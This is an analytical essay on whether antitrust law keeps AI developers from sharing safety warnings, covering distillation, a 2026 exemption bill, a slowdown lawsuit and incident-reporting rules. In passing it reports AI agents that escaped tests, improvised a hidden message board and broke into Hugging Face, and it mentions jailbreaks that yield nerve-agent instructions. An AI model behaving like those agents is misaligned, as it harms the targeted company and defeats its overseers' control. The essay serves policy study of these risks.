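Companies that wanted to warn each other about computer attacks once had similar worries. In April 2014 the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), acknowledged that lawyers had made some companies hesitant to share such warnings with competitors. In a joint statement, the agencies said they "do not believe that antitrust is – or should be – a roadblock" to legitimate sharing.

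The statement reassured companies about the two agencies, but it couldn't stop a private company or a state from suing. Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which became law in December 2015. Under the Act, private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange certain information about computer threats, or help each other deal with them, for cybersecurity purposes. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* concedes that the Act may not have changed much about what the law allowed, but argues that it made companies far more certain of what was allowed.

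The Act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress then revived it with short extensions, so a company relying on it has to check whether the latest extension is still in force. Even when the Act is in effect, it covers traditional computer security and leaves out most of the dangers that come from AI models themselves.

The two agencies also give less general advice than they used to. In 2000 they issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which explained how they judged joint projects in any industry. They withdrew the guidelines in late 2024 and later asked for public comments on a replacement. Several research groups urged them to cover AI safety in it. The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security when the bill's supporters made their case in the summer of 2026, and antitrust experts were still asking for it in November.

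A company can ask the Department of Justice or the FTC for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months. It can also register a joint research venture with the government, which limits the damages it might have to pay. Registration suits a formal project with a contract, but it doesn't help an engineer who finds a flaw and wants to call a competitor the same day.

### Distillation as a test case

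These doubts affect what developers tell each other about distillation, for example. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that Chinese companies had deceptively queried their models on an industrial scale and trained new models on the answers.

Suppose a foreign company opens 400 accounts at each of four American developers and spreads its questions among them. Any one developer may mistake the accounts for ordinary heavy users, but the pattern becomes much clearer if the four compare network addresses, payment details and the timing of questions. They can also check whether they received the same question, without revealing it, by comparing scrambled versions.

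In his June testimony, Meserole said the Forum's members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" just to discuss how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it.

Antitrust law gives AI companies some reason to treat identifying distillation differently from countering it. They only need to pool evidence to identify it, but countering it might involve joint limits on whom they serve. They might all refuse to serve a suspected customer, which resembles an illegal boycott, or agree to offer their newest models only to trusted customers at first, which resembles a limit on output. A developer that acted alone would achieve little, because a foreign company could copy a comparable model from another developer.

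Meserole testified that distillation had helped cut American models' lead over foreign ones from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated a smaller change in hacking ability, with models that anyone can download 6 to 10 months behind closed ones in 2025 and 4 to 7 months behind in mid-2026. Neither comparison shows how much of the change came from distillation, since foreign developers also make progress on their own.

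Distillation is a good test of whether developers' antitrust fears are sincere. A developer may keep quiet about an incident to avoid embarrassment, or about a dangerous capability to protect its lead. But all the American developers lose money when someone sells a cheap copy of their work, so they have a strong commercial reason to fight distillation together. If they still hold back from cooperating, antitrust law is a likely explanation. The evidence that they do hold back comes from the head of their industry body, who was asking Congress for clearer rules.

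The same commercial interest can make officials suspicious, because a joint campaign against distillation would protect large American companies from cheaper competitors as well as the public from copied models that lack safeguards.

### What the 2026 bill would allow

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with two members of the House of Representatives. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would protect cooperation on six kinds of risk:

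1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils, builds or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
2. AI gives substantial help to someone developing or using a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health.
4. AI substantially weakens people's ability to monitor it, control it or switch it off.
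5. AI improves itself, or helps to improve other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the first four.
6. Someone gets unauthorised access to AI, either creating one of these risks or acting for one of the four countries.

The bill covers the *potential* for such events, so companies could discuss near misses. Agents that escape from a test would probably fall under the fourth risk, and a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon would probably fall under the second. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to encourage self-harm would probably not qualify, although other developers would want to know about it.

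The bill protects the exchange of information and agreements to slow down, but on different terms.

| | Exchanging information or assistance | Agreeing to delay or limit AI |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Only to study, prevent or reduce a covered risk | Only to reduce a covered risk |
| Notice to the Department of Justice | None | In writing, before the delay begins |
| Explicit ban on price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts | Yes | No |
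| Who has to prove good faith and purpose | The companies | The companies |

Security must be the only purpose of the cooperation, apart from an "insubstantial part". Distillation, which the sponsors emphasise most, is a difficult case because companies that work together to stop it protect their own income as well as national security. A court would have to decide whether protecting income was an insubstantial part of the purpose. A company that receives information must also use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses.

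The exemption is an affirmative defence, so it doesn't stop anyone from suing. The company must then prove it is more likely than not that it acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the exemption covers. A cautious lawyer would therefore want a record of what each engineer said and why, which would rule out much of the casual contact that network operators rely on.

Companies that want to hold back their models together must first tell the Department of Justice which risk they are worried about and what they plan to restrict. They do not have to wait for approval, and the bill sets no limit on how long the delay may last. The notice stays secret. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop the companies if they fail to prove their good faith. The court can also stop them if the delay is likely to increase the risks overall, for example by giving less careful developers time to catch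 up.

The explicit ban on boycotts applies only to the exchange of information. Four developers could share evidence about a suspicious customer under the first column of the table. If they also agreed to cut that customer off, they might have to treat their agreement as one to limit the use of AI and notify the government first.

### The supporters' case

The bill's supporters include Google, the Future of Life Institute (which campaigns on the dangers of AI) and Health-ISAC (through which health organisations share warnings about computer attacks), according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office. The Law Reform Institute, which drafted its own proposal in 2025 and advised the bill's sponsors, makes the fullest argument for the bill in Just Security.

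The Institute mainly argues that legal review takes too long. An antitrust lawyer has to study the facts of each conversation, and busy researchers may give up before they get an answer. Employees of leading developers often say in private that their company's lawyers are a central reason for the lack of cooperation. Small developers outside the Forum have less money for legal advice. Guidance from the agencies would help, but like the 2014 guidance, it would not bind private plaintiffs or the states.

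Supporters also defend the clause on delays. A recent executive order asked developers to voluntarily give the government 30 days to examine a new model before release. Suppose several developers think 90 days would be safer. A developer that waits the extra 60 days alone may lose customers to the others, so each sticks to 30. They could solve this by agreeing to wait together, but antitrust law would probably stop them. Alder and Birch face the same dilemma over tracing attacks, but without this legal obstacle.

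The Institute considers it "highly unlikely" that companies could abuse the exemption, because they would have to prove their motives and the government could go to court. That depends on the government's willingness to act. Because the notices are secret, a private plaintiff is less likely to hear of a delay, and it would have trouble challenging one it didn't know about.

### Amodei's waiver and the lawsuit

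The debate changed when Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly building its own successors and because the break-in at Hugging Face had shown how a large group of agents could get out of control. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

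Amodei admitted some of the coordination in the second step would be "legally challenging". He asked the American government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support that day.

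Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Their suit, *Buist*, alleges that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which reduced the value of the subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged the pressure "not to unilaterally slow" their work.

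According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. This could be a weakness, because the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and rivals may lawfully reach the same opinion separately. Several executives praising an essay on the same day does not clearly show an agreement. But if the case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs' lawyers can demand private messages between the companies.

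The plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Nothing in the complaint is about sharing a jailbreak or warning a rival of a flaw. Even so, a lawyer who reads it may advise researchers to avoid all contact with competitors, because it is hard to predict which conversations a plaintiff will later describe as part of an agreement.

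*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. If the government sets the pace by law, companies don't have to agree on it among themselves.

### The critics' case

Republican senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, because they could use it to collude. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits to development.

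The Trump administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors out. If the leading developers agree to slow down, they can keep their lead while spending less to defend it, and they may set safety standards that smaller companies can't afford to meet. Aidan Gomez of Cohere made a similar complaint. The administration prefers that companies make voluntary promises to the government. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an accord on safety practices that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed at the White House on 29 September.

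In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) also call the request for an exemption a ruse. They accept some talks, though, and suggest how to structure them until the government takes charge.

The most detailed criticism comes from antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, questioned for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can easily change it when the technology changes, whereas a law may remain in force after it is outdated. A third thought developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public, and wanted direct regulation of AI.

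One of the experts cited the engineers' case of 1978 to argue that if courts excuse an anticompetitive agreement on safety grounds, other industries will ask them to excuse agreements that protect jobs or the environment. Judges and antitrust agencies have no particular skill at weighing such benefits against higher prices. That is a reason for someone else to decide, and supporters of the bill could answer that Congress should.

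The Chamber asked its experts about companies that slow or coordinate the release of new AI, not about companies that warn each other of flaws. Ferguson was also thinking of agreements to limit development. Their objections therefore apply much more to the bill's clause on delays than to its clause on sharing information. By putting both clauses in one bill, the sponsors have made it easier for opponents of a slowdown to block the less controversial clause on sharing information.

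Some lawyers think companies can cooperate on safety without action by Congress. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that a state government could authorise such work. The Supreme Court has accepted since 1943 that states may replace competition with their own rules, but the state has to adopt a clear policy and actively supervise the companies. This arrangement might work for an agreed delay, but it would be cumbersome for daily warnings between engineers.

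### The bill's progress

Schiff and Banks had first tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill. On 13 July they submitted an amendment to protect companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay, and the Senate set it aside for possible later action (Congressional Record, 2026). The separate bill, ten days later, would also have protected the agreement to delay. In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year, before negotiations. Neither version appears to have become law by early December 2026.

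### Whether the law is the main obstacle

Agencies and lawyers have taken antitrust fears seriously since at least 2014, and *Buist* shows that a lawsuit can follow within a week of a public conversation. But developers have still cooperated. The Forum's members exchange jailbreaks under their agreement, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and OpenAI has said more than once that it can talk to rivals about safety without a waiver. Members of NSP-SEC were tracing attacks across competing networks more than ten years before the agencies' 2014 statement.

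Some of the bill's supporters suspect that companies cite antitrust law to avoid sharing safety information. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which endorsed the bill, said that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". The Law Reform Institute calls antitrust law a central obstacle to cooperation but accepts that competition and personal rivalries may also limit it.

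Antitrust law is a serious barrier to an agreement among AI companies to slow development. It rightly makes them cautious, because such an agreement could harm customers even if the motives were good. The law is a smaller barrier to sharing information about vulnerabilities, which companies already do, though it probably slows the exchange and keeps small developers out.

When deciding whether to share incident reports, companies probably worry much less about antitrust than about being sued for negligence, and the bill doesn't protect them from negligence claims. In the earlier example, each company gained 5 from a rival's incident report but lost 7 by sharing its own, 6 of that from possible lawsuits. If antitrust accounts for 1 of those 6, an exemption reduces the loss from 7 to 6, and both companies still keep quiet.

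Guidance from the agencies would be an easy way to find out how much antitrust law deters developers from sharing safety information. The agencies could state that developers may share evidence of distillation and warnings about flaws, as they did in 2014 for information about computer attacks, without taking a position on a slowdown. Private plaintiffs could still sue, so some caution would be reasonable. But if the Forum's members still shared nothing about countering distillation after such guidance, antitrust law would be a much less plausible explanation.

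## Formal alternatives to voluntary sharing

An antitrust exemption would lower the legal risk of warning a rival, but each AI developer would still decide whether to do so. Other proposals depend less on that decision. They would pass warnings through a clearing house, let outside researchers report a flaw to every affected company, require developers to report incidents to a government, or create a new body to write common rules.

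### The clearing house in the AI Action Plan

Banks, hospitals and water companies in the United States have information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. A member tells its centre about an attack, and the centre warns the others, often without naming the victim. The centre saves effort as a route server does, because the victim sends one message instead of one to every competitor.

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan proposed an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI and assigned it jointly to the White House's cyber director, the Department of Homeland Security and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Cybersecurity Dive, this would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry. AI companies would probably use it to compare threats and brief the government, which could then warn other businesses about new malware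 or flaws in AI models.

In February 2026 the plan for an AI information-sharing centre was still a draft memo with no timeline, according to Nick Andersen of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that officials did not want to duplicate private groups' existing work. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's information-sharing centre, had raised a similar point in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. The AI centre does not appear to have opened by early December 2026.

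The government has set up a different clearing house, called Gold Eagle. President Trump ordered it on 2 June in *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), and the White House launched it in July. Stanciuc's *Gold Eagle* (2026) describes it as a way to pool and rank security flaws and coordinate the fixes. The Treasury leads it, and AI developers can choose whether to take part, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that it brings developers together with providers of essential services, but that the White House did not name the developers.

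Gold Eagle deals with flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, such as a hole in a hospital's database. It has no obvious way to handle a jailbreak or a warning that agents have escaped from a test. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown even for software flaws, though they thought the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

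CISA has a channel that fits AI developers better. Its January 2025 playbook for voluntarily sharing incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems sets out what the agency does with the information it receives (CISA, 2025). In August, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covered a report that called for CISA to be the lead agency for protecting the AI industry. But the White House has left CISA out of its public discussion of a new AI task force, as *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) noted in November. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026). An AI developer with an urgent warning for the American government has to work out which of several overlapping programmes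 should receive it, whereas NSP-SEC's members knew exactly whom to contact.

Companies have also proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which more than 120 organisations back, according to Axios' *Tech giants are pushing for a new AI agent incident reporting framework*. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to disclose certain mishaps with AI agents, including break-ins, data breaches, and cases where an agent kept probing a target after suspicion arose. Hugging Face helped write the first draft, which was released for public comment without a launch date for the exchange.

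### Reports from outside researchers

A clearing house can pass on only what its members tell it, and many people who find flaws in AI models don't work for a developer. Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that these people have no reliable way to report the flaws. Some email one company, some post the flaw on social media, and some say nothing because they fear losing their account or being sued.

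The paper proposes a standard report form that would record the affected models and how to reproduce the flaw. Each developer would run a programme to receive these reports, and would promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow its rules. A shared coordination centre would send each report to everyone who needs it.

Suppose a student finds a series of questions that gets three companies' chatbots to explain how to make a nerve agent. With such a centre, the report could travel like this:

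1. The student fills in one form and sends it to the centre.
2. The centre confirms that the flaw is real and works out which other models may have it.
3. It privately alerts those models' developers, and perhaps companies that have built products on them.
4. Each developer tests and fixes its own model before an agreed date.
5. After that date, the student may publish.

Software companies have worked under disclosure deadlines for decades. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes a software flaw 45 days after it first contacts the maker, whether or not the maker has fixed it, which puts pressure on slow companies. Deadlines are riskier for AI because retraining a model often makes a jailbreak less reliable without eliminating it, so publishing the jailbreak could help attackers for a long time.

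The main advantage of this arrangement for competing developers is that none of them has to call a rival. The student has no trade secret to protect and isn't embarrassed by the flaw. Three companies that each receive a report from a neutral centre also have little to fear from antitrust law. The centre could also alert developers outside the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, including Chinese ones.

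But outsiders can test only the models they can use. They could not have seen the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised in May 2026, and they can't discover a dangerous capability in an unreleased model. A centre that stored unfixed jailbreaks would also be an attractive target for thieves.

### Legal duties to report incidents

California and the European Union now require frontier developers to report incidents that the public might otherwise never learn about, and New York's law takes effect in January. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ calculations, with stricter duties for those with large revenues. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The EU's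 AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice gives guidance on meeting that duty and sets deadlines for reporting.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Trigger | Death or injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely | Largely the same events | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach; a death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
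| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
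| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests; the state publishes an anonymous yearly summary from 2027 | The office publishes a yearly report | EU rules protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ more than the table suggests. For a company with $20 billion in yearly sales, 3% is $600 million.

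OpenAI worked out on 20 July 2026 that its own agents were probably responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. If all three sets of rules had been in force and had applied, it would have had to report the break-in by 23 July in New York, 25 July in Europe and 4 August in California. It told the public on 21 July, before all three deadlines.

These rules probably would not all have applied. Nobody died, so the agents' behaviour would count in California only if they had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Europe's category for cybersecurity breaches is a closer fit, although lawyers could argue over whether it covers an unreleased model that attacks another company.

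The message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May would probably not have met any of these triggers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes events that could have caused harm but did not. California does collect some early warnings. The largest developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

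Every reporting deadline also depends on what the company knows. A developer that doesn't investigate an odd alert may have nothing to report, so a strict duty with heavy penalties can discourage developers from investigating.

None of these laws requires the authority to warn other developers. California's office can pass a report to other parts of government, but a rival may learn of it only from the anonymous yearly summary. Suppose one company reports in February that a common testing tool lets agents reach the internet. The authority can check whether that company has dealt with the problem, while five others keep using the tool. Reporting helps a government supervise developers, but developers still need another way to warn each other.

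### A standards body without a regulator

The new body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could write common rules for such reports. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar organisation funded mostly by industry, according to The Straits Times. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the idea stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The three companies then decided to set up a group on their own and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They tentatively call the group the Standards Authority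 for Frontier AI.

According to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of that reporting by 李, the body would support outside testing of models before release, set standards for reporting incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their earlier safety promises, and certify auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it should test models itself, which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does. They also expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of assessments.

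A reporting standard could help AI developers even if they shared no more than they do now. Today one developer might call an escaped agent a security incident, while another might treat it as a failed test. With a common definition, each could compare its rivals' reports with its own. Certified auditors could also make a rival's information easier to trust.

The comparison with FINRA is misleading on enforcement, however. American law generally requires brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA. An AI developer that left the new body could keep selling its models, and Stan notes that the body's enforcement powers remain undefined. The body could still embarrass a member or refuse to certify its auditors, but those penalties matter only if customers, insurers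 or governments take notice of them.

李 also reports a fear that the body could become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to answer public concern. The Forum's interests already include incident reporting and safety standards, so the founders will have to explain what the new body can do that the Forum can't.

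### The case for binding rules

On 16 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed the plan, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate to argue that companies should not write their own rules (ARI, 2026). The signatories include Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. They accused developers of not being fully open about times they lost control of unreleased models, and wrote that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow.

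The coalition wants the government to set enforceable safety standards and independent auditors to examine models whether or not the developer agrees. It also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. The coalition does not ask in its letter for a duty to report incidents, but its complaint about hidden incidents is a good argument for one. A week later, two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced a bill that would require some AI companies to disclose more and would make the Federal Trade Commission responsible for enforcement (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

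The Frontier Model Forum had set out the opposing case in May. It fears that companies will share less if sharing can lead to a legal duty to report. It also warns that overly broad definitions could produce so many reports that officials miss the serious ones, and that vague definitions lead companies to report inconsistently. Early deadlines, it adds, can force companies to guess at causes. The EU's code largely addresses the deadline problem. A company first sends a short report, updates it at least every four weeks, and sends a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

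### Whether duties reduce voluntary sharing

How a duty to report affects sharing depends on what triggers it. In the earlier example, a company kept quiet about an incident because sharing would cost it 7, mostly in possible lawsuits, and gain it only 5. Now suppose the law requires the company to report the incident to a regulator whether or not it tells its rivals. Much of the legal exposure comes from that report, so telling rivals might add only 3 in legal costs. The company also loses 1 in competitive advantage, which brings the cost of sharing to 4. That is less than the gain of 5, so the duty to report has made sharing worthwhile.

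The reverse can happen if sharing triggers the duty. Suppose a company loses 2 by telling its rivals about a minor near miss but gains 5 from what they tell it, so it shares. If it must also report to a regulator any near miss it mentions in a sharing group, and loses another 5 by doing so, it will stop sharing. The Forum's warning is right about this kind of rule, but it is not an argument against a duty to report serious incidents regardless of who else hears about them.

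Aviation has combined mandatory and voluntary reporting for decades. American aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents. Pilots and others can also report smaller mistakes to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA receives roughly 100,000 of these reports in a typical recent year and removes the names of the people who sent them. The aviation regulator normally does not penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though this protection excludes accidents and crimes.

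Denmark went further in 2001 by making it compulsory to report even minor safety events in aviation, while promising reporters confidentiality and freedom from punishment in most cases. Its air traffic control company received about 980 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before. Because Denmark introduced the duty and the protections together, their separate effects are unclear, but the figures show that a broad duty to report doesn't necessarily discourage people from reporting.

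Both examples concern individuals more than companies. A pilot can stay anonymous among many thousands, but a report about hundreds of AI agents would point to a handful of developers. The pilot also worries mainly about losing a licence, while a developer may worry more about lawsuits and its share price.

Cybersecurity is a closer comparison, but the evidence is weaker. American hospitals must report large breaches of patient data to the government, which publishes a list of them, and hospitals still exchange warnings through Health-ISAC. This shows that a duty to report can coexist with a sharing group, though nobody knows how much the hospitals would share without the duty. A broader American rule on reporting computer attacks might have let researchers compare sharing before and after it took effect, but as of February 2026 CISA had not issued it.

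People who run sharing groups emphasise legal protection. Homeland Security recently replaced a council where companies discussed threats with the government, and the new version lacks the old one's liability protection. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* quotes its security chief, Errol Weiss, as saying that the government must address the legal exposure that stops companies from discussing sensitive incidents. Weiss speaks for companies that would benefit from such protection, but the aviation record supports him. SB 53 exempts a developer's report from public-records requests, but it offers no protection from penalties comparable to what pilots receive, and it doesn't stop people harmed by the incident from suing.

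## Where AI developers resemble network operators and where they do not

Laws and new organisations would matter less if AI developers could help each other by custom, as network operators do. The argument that they could has six premises:

1. The companies are few, know one another and expect to keep dealing with one another.
2. Each company gains at once from cooperating.
3. The others can see when a company breaks the agreement.
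4. They can punish it at a cost they can bear.
5. The companies' staff share a professional identity that crosses company lines.
6. The information they share does not decide which company wins.

According to the argument, network operators meet these conditions and cooperate, so AI developers that meet them should be able to share safety information in the same way. The argument doesn't automatically fail if developers don't meet a condition, because operators don't fully meet every condition either. If operators cooperated without meeting one, developers might too.

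### Few companies with an uncertain future together

There are far fewer AI developers than network operators. The internet has about 77,900 active networks, while the Frontier Model Forum has six members. Six companies also signed the White House accord on AI safety in September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Four companies belong to both groups, so there are only eight in total. The leaders of eight companies can easily know one another, but neither group includes a Chinese developer.

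Network operators can be much surer than AI developers that they will keep dealing with each other, because no network can become so dominant that it stops needing the rest. But some people in AI expect that one developer could pull so far ahead that it no longer needs its rivals' help or fears their disapproval. If AI can build its own successors, a small lead might grow very quickly.

A company that expects this gives less weight to future dealings, and that weight is d in the condition for repeated cooperation. Suppose a developer discounts future money at 1% a month and sees a 3% chance each month that someone takes a decisive lead. That chance comes to about 31% over a year, but it lowers d only from 0.99 to 0.96, which hardly matters for small favours. It matters more when the developer would gain 20 from cheating instead of 5, as in the earlier example of the stolen customer. A 9%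 chance of getting caught is then enough to deter the developer if d is 0.99, but the chance has to be 35% if d is 0.96.

Rivals probably also become less willing to share as a decisive moment approaches. The aerospace engineers von Hippel described stopped trading know-how when an important contract was about to be awarded. Developers might likewise stop sharing safety information when they think self-improving AI is close, which is when they would most need each other's warnings.

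The problem remains even when people have good intentions. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes it from inside Anthropic, where he worked for almost two years. If employees believe that their company is more likely than its competitors to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. They also have a reason to keep thinking badly of the competitors, because a kinder view would make their own speed harder to justify. Zarkesh left partly because he had lost confidence in Anthropic, so he is not a neutral witness. But Amodei accepts part of the point. He wrote in November that being ahead lets a company pull others towards good practice more strongly, and that it also accelerates the field.

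The best argument that AI developers would still cooperate is that nobody knows who would take the lead. A developer that might lose has reason to keep its rivals' goodwill. If it never mentioned a flaw and the winner's AI had the same flaw, it could suffer the consequences. Individual researchers also expect their careers to outlast the current race, and some will end up working for a competitor.

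### Gains that come later

Peering saves both networks money from the first day. Collier and Clayton mention that Yahoo's entire peering policy in the early 2000s was reportedly the word "Yes!" When an AI developer warns a rival about a jailbreak, only the rival benefits immediately, and it may return the favour months later or not at all.

Network operators have also had to cooperate without an immediate gain. Blocking forged packets mostly protects other networks, yet engineers at competing companies persuaded many networks to do it. An immediate gain is therefore helpful but not essential. Cooperation was slow without one, however. Regular tracing of forged packets began 23 years after the 1998 standard that asked every network to filter them, and few people in AI think they have that long.

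Developers can shorten the wait by exchanging things at the same time, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's models. They may also gain from preventing a rival's accident, because a government alarmed by one company may restrict the others. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because it had similar capabilities. Restrictions can therefore spread from one developer to the next, but this case is not evidence that sharing would have helped, because officials were reacting to the models' capabilities, which a warning between the companies would not have changed.

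### Breaches that may never show

Operators notice a failed connection within minutes. Two routers that exchange routes also send each other regular signals, and the BGP standard suggests that a router close the connection if it receives nothing from its neighbour for 90 seconds. If the engineers miss the alarm, their customers will call to report the failure.

By contrast, when an AI developer withholds a warning, its rivals can't tell. They would also hear nothing if the developer had never found the flaw, or had seen it without understanding it, as OpenAI's incident-response leaders did with the agents' message board. If no accident follows, nobody has a reason to investigate. If one does, the company that has it may never learn that a competitor knew about the danger.

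The most serious mismatch between the two industries is in how likely a failure to cooperate is to be detected, and it compounds the problem of an uncertain future. The chance that an operator notices a dead link is close to 100%. If rivals have only a 5% chance of discovering a withheld warning, even a patient developer with a discount factor (d) of 0.99 would give in to the large temptation, because deterring it takes a 9% chance of discovery.

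But operators could not always see breaches either. For years nobody could easily tell which networks were letting out forged packets. Engineers made these breaches visible by tracing the packets instead of relying on trust.

AI developers could try something similar with the outside evaluators that Amodei proposed in September. A team from an organisation such as METR would have ongoing access to a company like an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. According to Korbak and colleagues, Sam Altman publicly committed OpenAI to the same kind of access on 12 September. An evaluator who worked inside several companies might notice that one of them had known for months about a flaw that still threatened another.

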